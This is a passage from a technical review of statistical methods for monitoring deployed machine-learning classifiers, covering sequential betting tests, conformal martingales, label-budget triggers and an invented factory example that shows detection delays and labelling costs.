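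The running average makes the method slow to react to a late change. Suppose the factory's error rate is 10% for n labels and then 18%. The running error reaches 15% only after another 1.67n labels, since (0.10n + 0.18 × 1.67n)/(2.67n) = 0.15. After 4,000 normal labels, this takes almost 6,700 more, even before any allowance for sampling error. A shorter rise in the error rate might never bring the running error above the limit.

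Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method that looks back from the present for evidence of a change. When the method is applied to a model's losses, its expected delay is shorter for larger increases in the error rate.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

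Supervised risk monitoring uses only inputs with human labels. Zhang and colleagues add machine labels, using the prediction-powered estimator described earlier. Each step of their experiments had one input with a true label and 15 without. A second model labelled all 16, and they used the true label to correct for that model's bias. They set the weight on the machine labels using only the previous 60 steps, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

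The guarantee is the same as for supervised monitoring. Like the estimator, it holds even if the second model is inaccurate, but the inputs with true labels must be a random sample of current production inputs.

In the image experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the CIFAR-10 images that a network was classifying. In the language-model experiment, a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice and other benchmark questions, which became harder from step 200. The table shows the approximate step of each event.

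| Event | Images | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| True running error exceeds the limit | 600 | 280 |
| Prediction-powered alarm | 760 | 500 |
| Supervised alarm | 800 | 530 |

Machine labels reduced the delay from 200 to 160 steps for images and from 250 to 220 for the language model. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the image experiment.

A better labeller led to earlier alarms. In the language-model experiment, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen labeller. Adjusting the weight on the machine labels mattered most for weak labellers. With a fixed weight, the average alarm came at step 461 with GPT-4.1 and step 528 with Qwen.

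Zhang and colleagues also used the image network's own probabilities in place of a second model. A network's own predictions can't help when the loss only counts errors, so they used a loss that also reflects confidence, the squared difference between the probabilities and the true label. The alarm came at step 760, compared with 790 for supervised monitoring.

These delays may be longer in practice. The total false alarm probability in the main experiments was 25%, and a 5% limit would require stronger evidence. The harder questions were also an unusually severe shift, because the researchers chose questions that a larger Qwen model had answered wrongly.

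### Predicting errors without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace true errors with the output of an error estimator, a second model trained to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. They use labelled reference data to choose a threshold above which the predicted errors are mostly real, then monitor the share of production inputs whose predicted error exceeds it.

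Suppose the factory's network misclassifies 10% of reference parts. The error estimator flags 10.5% of all reference parts: 6% that the network misclassified and 4.5% that it classified correctly. In production, the estimator flags 16% of parts. If false flags still make up no more than 4.5% of all parts, correctly flagged errors must make up at least 11.5%. The factory can compare this with the earlier 6%, using a confidence sequence to allow for sampling error.

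The calculation assumes that false flags have not become more common, averaged over the time since monitoring began. If the weakened lamp led the estimator to flag many dim photographs that the network still classified correctly, the factory could get a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their tests, but a team can't check it in production without labels. The assumption protects only against false alarms, so the monitor will still miss a new kind of error if the estimator doesn't recognise it.

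In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on photographs of faces and then increased the share of blond men, on whom it did badly. Monitoring the share of flagged inputs worked nearly as well as monitoring the true errors. Monitoring the average predicted error raised the alarm much later.

They then tested both approaches on thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, using random forests instead of neural networks. Monitoring the flagged inputs detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error, so monitoring the flagged inputs can work even if the estimator only roughly separates large errors from small ones.

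The method did worse on natural shifts, detecting 48% of the harmful ones in US census data from other states and years. Only about 2% of its alarms were false, so an alarm was good evidence of a harmful shift, but the absence of an alarm didn't rule one out.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale applies the betting test to unusual inputs instead of errors. Each input gets a score, such as the network's confidence. Its conformal p-value is roughly the share of all scores so far that are at or below its own, with ties broken at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

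The monitor can then bet that low p-values will become more common. For example, it could multiply its evidence by 2(1 − p) after each input. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the evidence by 1.9, and one of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.2. The average factor is 1 if nothing has changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, under exchangeability, the evidence from bets of this kind has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α. This bet would miss the factory's new coating, which raises confidence, so the factory would also need a bet on high p-values.

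Changed inputs soon stop looking unusual because the monitor adds every new score to the pool. This is called test-time contamination. Suppose the factory has 1,000 normal scores, and every later score is lower than all 1,000. The first changed input has a p-value near 0. After 1,000 changed inputs, new p-values lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. After 9,000, they average 0.45, close to the 0.5 average for normal inputs.

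A shift that is present from the first production input can't be detected if the pool starts empty, because the changed inputs are exchangeable with one another. Podkopaev and Ramdas confirmed this in simulations of a harmful label shift, using scores based on true labels. Even when 100 normal inputs came first, the method detected the shift in only a small fraction of the 50 runs, although accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points. The evidence also behaved similarly under slow harmful and slow benign drift.

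### Comparing new inputs with a fixed reference set

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) avoids contamination by comparing every new input with the same reference set. But if the reference scores happen to be slightly high, normal production scores will seem low, and a monitor could keep winning bets even though nothing has changed. The method therefore subtracts a penalty from each bet to allow for error in the reference set.

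A standard form of this penalty, at 95% confidence, is √(ln 40/(2n)) for n reference inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the average p-value must differ from 0.5 by more than 0.043 before the evidence can grow. With 20 inputs, it must differ by more than 0.30, which only an extreme shift would cause.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove the need for this penalty. The n reference scores divide the possible scores into n + 1 intervals. If nothing has changed, the probability that production input t falls into interval j is

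(1 + N_j)/(n + t),

where N_j is the number of earlier production inputs in that interval. With 100 reference scores, each interval starts with a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. If 5 of the first 50 production inputs fall into the lowest interval, the probability that the next one does is 6/151, or about 4%. Many inputs in one interval suggest that the reference scores left a wide gap there, and the formula accounts for this. The monitor bets against these probabilities instead of assuming that all intervals are equally likely.

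The comparison used severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with the spread of the network's class probabilities as the score. The corruption began with the first production image. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect the shift in 80% of runs.

| Reference images | Growing pool | Fixed set with penalty | Predictive ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | More than 5,000 | 28 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
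| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

With so few reference images, the penalty did more harm than contamination did. The new method's 5% limit applies to the false alarm rate averaged over the reference sets a team might have drawn, so the rate for a particular set can exceed 5%.

Even an unlimited stream of production inputs can't make up for too few reference inputs. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and shift by half a standard deviation. Kuang and Xia's bound implies that with 20 reference scores and a 5% false alarm limit, no test that is valid for every distribution can have more than about a 72% chance of detecting this shift.

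Liu and colleagues address late changes with the divided evidence described above. They kept the penalty, which had much less effect in their tests because they usually had more reference inputs. In one simulation, the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' method rose from 24 inputs for an immediate shift to 216 for a shift after 4,000 normal inputs. When corrupted ImageNet photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, Liu and colleagues' method had a median delay of 51 images with 1,000 reference images, compared with 245 for the older method.

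### What each guarantee covers

All these methods can limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%, but they don't count the same alarms as false.

| Method | Condition under which an alarm counts as false |
|---|---|
| Betting test on labelled errors | The error rate has never exceeded the limit |
| Supervised or prediction-powered monitoring | The running error has never exceeded the reference error plus the tolerance |
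| Error estimator | The running share of large errors has stayed within tolerance, and false flags have not become more common |
| Conformal martingale on unlabelled inputs | The distribution of scores has not changed |

If the factory installed a better lamp and accuracy rose to 92%, an alarm from the conformal martingale would correctly signal that the photographs had changed, but the factory would consider it false because accuracy hadn't fallen. As explained earlier, neither the conformal martingale nor the error estimator can detect that the customer has adopted a stricter definition without announcing it, so the factory would need one of the labelled methods for that.

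*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the data so that conformal martingales adapt to mild covariate shifts. The method is designed to raise alarms only for harmful shifts and to distinguish concept shift from inputs that the old data don't cover, though recognising concept shift still requires labels.

The choice of score also determines what a monitor can detect. In Kuang and Xia's simulations, tests for generally higher or lower scores almost never detected a change that only made the scores more spread out, while a test for spread detected it almost every time. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that a team rarely knows the direction of a future shift. Betting lets the team change what it monitors as it learns more, as long as it chooses each bet before seeing the next input.

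The guarantees also fail if the data are more closely related than the method assumes. Suppose the factory labels parts in pairs from the same mould, and the network is always right about both or wrong about both. With an error rate of exactly 12%, the betting test's factor should average 1. For each pair, however, it averages 0.12 × 1.5² + 0.88 × 0.932² = 1.034, so the evidence grows on average even though the error rate is within the limit. Labelling parts drawn at random from each day's production would avoid this.

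Such dependence is common in forecasting, where one day's error resembles the next. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that overlapping forecasts and model updates can strengthen it. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a sequential monitor triggered automatic responses that did damage. A different detector, run on the same data, raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested, so replacing the monitor would not have solved the problem. The paper recommends that teams report how many alarms a monitor raises on clean data, using the same software and run length as in production. The factory could do this with past periods of known good performance, keeping the parts in their original order.

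## Deciding when to pay for more labels

A small continuous audit collects labels slowly. If the invented factory labels 1% of its parts, it has to make about 20,000 parts to collect 200 labels. A two-stage monitor can be faster. It constantly runs a check that needs no labels, and when the result looks suspicious, a labelling trigger sends more production inputs to people to label. The monitor uses only the labels to decide whether to raise an alarm.

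A false trigger wastes some labelling but doesn't stop production, so a team can make the trigger more sensitive than an alarm. Suppose the factory's check goes off on 10% of normal days, and the labels then wrongly indicate a drop in accuracy 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, a false alarm occurs on 0.5% of normal days. However, the two stages combined miss more harmful shifts than either would alone. If the check detects 80% of harmful shifts and the labels confirm 95% of those, the monitor detects 76%.

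### The digit experiment, from trigger to retraining

The digit experiment by Guerriero and colleagues, described at the start, is an early, small demonstration of this design. They trained the network on only 1,000 images. The trigger was set to request labels when the accuracy predicted by a pseudo-oracle was below 80% or more than 5 points below the pre-release accuracy of 86.1%. The threshold was therefore 81.1% at first.

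When labelling began, DeepEST chose 500 images from the batch for people to label. It favours images that the network is likely to misclassify and corrects for this in its estimate. The team added the labelled images to its training and verification data and retrained the network before the next batch. The table shows the results, averaged over five repetitions, for the pseudo-oracle that used rules about the input forms. From the fourth batch on, the correct labels of 2 and 7 were swapped.

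| Batch | True accuracy | Pseudo-oracle's prediction | Estimate from 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 82.5% | – |
| 4 | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 88.8% | 85.0% | – |
| 8 | 89.4% | 85.1% | – |

With the other pseudo-oracle, SelfChecker, which never triggered labelling, nobody retrained the network, and accuracy was still about 70% in the eighth batch.

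The forms supplied information that the images lacked. One form accepted only 1, 4 and 7, and another accepted only 2 and 5. After the swap, an image that looked like a 2 arrived on the form for 1, 4 and 7. The network still classified it as a 2, which that form did not accept.

Accuracy recovered slowly at first, probably because the new labels conflicted with the old ones. For the fifth and sixth batches, the training data still included old images with the original labels for 2 and 7. For the seventh, the team trained only on the 1,500 images labelled since the swap, and accuracy rose to 88.8%. A team that understood the change could have swapped the labels on the old 2s and 7s and kept all its training data.

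The experiment doesn't show that the pseudo-oracle was better than a plain random audit, because Guerriero and colleagues didn't compare the two. Suppose people had labelled 100 random images from every batch and raised an alarm whenever fewer than 80 predictions were correct. They would have detected the fall in accuracy to 70% in the fourth batch with a probability of about 98%, and raised a false alarm in about 4% of normal batches. Detecting a smaller drop would require a larger audit, which would make a good trigger more valuable.

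The trigger threshold, 81.1%, was also too close to the accuracy predicted for normal batches. For the first three batches, the pseudo-oracle predicted between 82.5% and 83.3%, although true accuracy was about 86%. Sampling error alone would push such predictions below the threshold in roughly one normal batch in 13. Comparing each prediction with the pseudo-oracle's past predictions would be better, because a constant error would then not cause false triggers.

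### Which changes a rule can catch

Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, tested a similar pseudo-oracle, ICOS, on twelve image networks. ICOS marks a prediction as wrong if it breaks any of three kinds of rule:

- Experts write rules about where the inputs come from, such as the digits each form accepts.
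- A program extracts rules from the training data, such as which pixels are dark in images of a 1.
- A program also learns which patterns in the network's output probabilities accompany correct predictions.

The researchers trained digit networks on data with the labels of two digits swapped, then used the networks on normal digits. ICOS estimated accuracy much better than SelfChecker when the swapped digits were 2 and 7, which have different forms. Both methods did badly when the digits were 6 and 8, which share a form. With these three forms, the rules can detect 31 of the 45 possible swaps, so swapping 2 and 7 was a favourable test.

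The automatic rules add false alarms. ICOS marked less than 1% of correct predictions as errors on handwritten digits, but between 36% and 46% on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Keeping every rule extracted from the training data, instead of only the most reliable ones, helped ICOS find about 26% more of the errors on average, but raised its false positive rate on digits almost fifteenfold. A rule that follows from how the inputs arise causes no false alarms as long as it is true, so a factory should look for such rules first.

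### MLDemon: regular labels with an adjustable gap

An input trigger is useful only if the inputs and accuracy change together. MLDemon, a method by Ginart and colleagues, checks this before relying on the inputs. It labels a batch of inputs at regular intervals and computes an anomaly signal from the unlabelled data. It lengthens the interval between batches only if the signal has tracked accuracy in the past.

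Suppose the factory labels 200 parts out of every 10,000, and accuracy has fallen whenever the photographs became darker. The factory could then label 200 out of every 20,000 while brightness is normal, which would halve its labelling costs. If brightness and accuracy had changed independently, it would keep labelling 200 out of every 10,000.

A signal that has tracked past changes in accuracy may not track the next one, so the factory should limit the number of parts it makes between rounds of labeling to the number it is willing to make during an undetected drop in accuracy.

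Ginart and colleagues analyse gradual drift, for which an adjustable gap between batches works well. If accuracy can change by at most 1 point per 10,000 parts, lengthening the gap to 20,000 parts means it can change by at most 2 points between batches. A sudden change could move accuracy much further from the last measurement before the next batch.

### How much time an input trigger saves

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) studies how to detect a sudden rise in error with few labels. A change in the inputs shouldn't raise an alarm by itself, as one of the paper's examples shows. A model trained on census data from California to predict people's income had an error rate of 17.1% in that state. The average inputs in South Dakota and Washington, DC differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 27.8% in South Dakota and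 14.9% in DC.

In Cao's monitors, the inputs alone can trigger labelling but not an alarm. The alarm depends on a version of the betting test that uses the resulting labels. The main experiments cap the probability of a false alarm at 5% over the first 50,000 inputs.

In the invented factory, the same setting would require about 915 labels if error rose from 10% to 18% and the test used a 12% limit. Collecting them would take about 915 parts if the factory labelled every part from the moment of the change, but about 91,500 if it labelled a fixed 1%. A fast monitor therefore labels few inputs in normal times and many soon after a change.

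Past labels can prompt this increase, but they can't reveal a change that happened after the last one, so the increase has to wait for the next label. Cao proves that, with a small budget and strict control of false alarms, the worst-case delay in detecting a change is at least the time needed to gather evidence when labelling every input, plus the wait for the next label. That wait adds about 100 inputs when 1% of inputs are labelled and about 500 when 0.2% are. An input trigger can avoid most of it if the harmful change also shifts the inputs, but no rule can avoid it if the inputs stay the same.

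Cao tested three kinds of rule on the income model:

- **Input trigger:** compare the average of several features in each block of about 350 to 400 inputs with the California average. If they differ too much, label every input in the next block.
- **Past labels:** label inputs one after another while they show many errors, then pause for a fixed number of inputs once they look normal.
- **Random audit:** label a fixed share of inputs.

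The next table gives the average number of inputs between a switch from California to South Dakota and the alarm. The budget is the share of inputs the rule may label in normal times. For past labels, it shows the best of three versions. Cao stopped each run after 200,000 inputs and counted a run with no alarm as a delay of 200,000 inputs, so the longest random-audit delays are too low.

| Budget | Input trigger | Past labels | Random audit |
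|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,156 | 3,972 | 82,920 |
| 0.5% | 1,225 | 7,010 | 155,557 |
| 0.2% | 1,293 | 16,255 | 195,950 |

The input trigger was nearly as fast as labelling every input from the start, which took 878 inputs to raise an alarm. With the smallest budget, the random audit raised no alarm in 460 of 500 runs. Across all six harmful shifts, in this task and another on commuting times, the best past-label rule took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger.

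Much of that difference comes from the particular past-label rules tested. At a 0.5% budget, the rule in the table took about 6,100 more inputs than full labelling, and the theorem accounts for only 200 of them. Even after the shift, 72% of predictions were correct, so a few labels in a row could easily look normal and cause another long pause in labelling. A better rule based on past labels might be much faster, but Cao leaves open how close such a rule can come to the theoretical minimum.

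The input trigger also doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to confirm a drop. The 1% random audit used about 830 labels in South Dakota, roughly as many as full labelling did. The trigger's advantage is that people label the inputs soon after the change.

### Costly benign shifts and missed drops

The trigger kept labelling almost every input even after a benign shift. When the income model moved from California to DC, where its error was lower, the trigger labelled between 99.79% and 99.87% of inputs. The budget had limited labelling only while the inputs resembled California's. At the invented factory's €2 per inspection, labelling 200,000 inputs after such a shift would cost almost €400,000, compared with €4,000 for a 1% audit.

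A modified trigger needed fewer labels because it started using the new inputs as its reference once enough labels showed that error was below the limit. It needed labels for about 2% of inputs over the whole DC period, and less than 1% in the second half. It took no longer than the original trigger to detect the harmful shifts, but Cao tested it only on the income task.

The opposite problem occurred when error rose but the inputs didn't change. Cao simulated this by randomly reversing whether 15% of predictions counted as correct, which raised the income model's error to 27.0%. Within 200,000 inputs, the input trigger missed 153 of 500 such increases with a 1% budget, 316 with 0.5% and 458 with 0.2%. It detected the others only because normal variation sometimes set it off. A past-label rule detected all of them, with average delays of about 4,900 to 19,000 inputs.

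Cao's hybrid rule gives half of the labelling budget to the input trigger and half to the past-label rule. It labels an input when either selects it and uses all the labels in one alarm test. On the income task with a 0.5% budget, the hybrid took only about 2% longer than the input trigger to detect accuracy drops after harmful input shifts. It also detected every accuracy drop that occurred while the inputs were unchanged, though it took 1.9 times as long as the past-label rule did with the full budget.

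The hybrid still labelled almost every input after a benign shift in the commuting task, so it needs a cap on labelling or a way to update its reference. On the same task, with the smallest labelling budget, it also missed 49 of 500 accuracy drops in which the inputs had not changed. Small increases in error are hard to detect with any of these rules. When the income model's error rose to 21.0%, less than a percentage point above the 20.1% limit, even an improved past-label rule needed about 104,000 inputs on average to detect the increase with a 0.5% labelling budget.

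All the models on census data used decision trees rather than neural networks. The alarm test depends only on which predictions were wrong, so it works the same way for both. The input trigger may not work the same way for a neural network, because the network's input images or internal features could change in ways that a block average doesn't show. Cao's experiments also assume that labels arrive immediately, which is realistic for factory inspections but not for loan repayments.

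### Linking labels to a response

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) also describes how to choose what to do after a suspicious result. Its system, Drift2Act, uses changes in the inputs and in the model's confidence to decide how many randomly chosen recent inputs to label. From those labels, it calculates an upper limit on the recent error rate. If that limit is within the allowed rate, the system continues and may make small adjustments. If not, it hands decisions to people or another fallback, then schedules retraining or a return to an earlier model.

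In tests on tissue images from several hospitals, Drift2Act had no safety violations and recovered from shifts in 62 steps on average. A version without the upper limit had 7 violations and took 98 steps to recover. Retraining on a fixed schedule led to 9 violations and cost 41.5 units, compared with 24.6 for Drift2Act. These costs depend on the prices the researchers chose, such as 12 units for retraining and 0.05 for a label.

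Requiring proof of safety can also interrupt a system that is working well. Suppose the factory finds 20 errors in 200 labels. Hoeffding's bound, a standard method, gives a 95% upper limit of 18.7% on the error rate. That is above the factory's 15% maximum, so inspectors would have to take over even though accuracy might still be 90%. With the same share of errors, the factory would need about 600 labels in total to lower the limit to 15%. The extra labels may be worthwhile when a wrong decision could injure someone, but for ordinary parts the factory could reasonably wait for evidence that accuracy has dropped.

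### A monitoring plan for the invented factory

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, describes monitoring as starting from expected behaviour, a baseline and an acceptable range. For the invented factory, the baseline is 90% test accuracy and the minimum is 85%. Suppose it makes 10,000 parts a day and inspectors can label a sample on the same day. A plan could then have six parts:

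1. **Tolerance.** Keep accuracy at 85% or above. Also set a maximum share of defective parts among those passed, because shifts with similar accuracy can let through very different numbers of defects.
2. **Background audit.** Label 100 random parts a day, both passed and rejected, using the customer's current specification. This costs €200 a day.
3. **Trigger.** Check brightness, average confidence and the share called defective every day. Set each threshold so that it would have gone off on 1% of past good days, and include unusually high confidence. If any check goes off, label 500 more random parts the next day.
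4. **Label cap.** Continue while the checks remain abnormal, up to 2,000 extra labels for one suspected shift.
5. **Alarm rule.** Use all the labels in a betting test with a 12% error limit. Reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and raise an alarm when it reaches 10,000.
6. **Response.** Find the cause, protect customers from defective parts in the meantime, and repair the camera, data or classifier.

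The extra parts must be a random sample of all production, not only the dim photographs, or the test could raise a false alarm.

The table gives approximate averages for four changes, assuming the test uses nearly the best stakes.

| Change in the invented factory | True accuracy | Trigger | Labels before the alarm | Days before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dim photographs | 82% | Yes | 610 | 2 |
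| More defects | 82.5% | Yes | 720 | 3 |
| Stricter definition | 82% | No | 610 | 6 |
| Better lamp | 92% | Yes | – | No alarm expected |

The stricter definition takes longest to detect because only the background audit can reveal it. Until then, the classifier would pass about 800 more defective parts a day than before. Doubling the audit to 200 parts would halve the delay and cost another €200 a day.

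False triggers would use far fewer labels. If the three checks go off independently, at least one will go off on about 3% of normal days, adding an average of 15 labels a day. Putting those 15 labels into the background audit instead would shorten the delay for the stricter definition only from 6.1 to 5.3 days, while using them for the trigger shortens the delay for dim photographs from about 6 days to 2.

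After the lamp improves, the checks keep giving abnormal results until the factory reaches its cap. The 2,000 extra labels cost €4,000 and show an accuracy of 92%, to within about 1.2 points. The factory can then use the new photographs as the reference for its checks. If the labels instead showed 86% accuracy, the interval would be about 84.5% to 87.5%, and accuracy could be below the minimum. The factory should then keep the old reference and decide whether to pay for more labels.

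While the error rate stays at or below 12%, false alarms are on average at least 10,000 labels apart, or 100 days of background audits. The rule can also raise an alarm when the error rate is between 12% and 15%, which is still within tolerance. A 15% limit would avoid most of these alarms, but detecting a rise to 18% would take about 2,700 labels, or 27 days. With the 12% limit, an alarm should therefore start an investigation before anyone replaces the classifier.

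The right repair depends on the cause. A weak lamp needs replacing, and an earlier version of the classifier would probably do no better with dim photographs. If the definition of a defect has changed, inspectors should relabel the old training and test parts before developers retrain the classifier, to avoid the kind of conflicting labels that probably slowed recovery in the digit experiment. Until the new classifier is ready, the factory may have to inspect all 8,200 parts that the old one passes each day, at a cost of €16,400, because the old classifier's confidence doesn't show which parts break the new rule.

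The developers should keep some of the newly labelled parts out of retraining and use them to test the new classifier. Its test accuracy then becomes the baseline for monitoring, and the factory should restart the alarm test with parts made after the repair.
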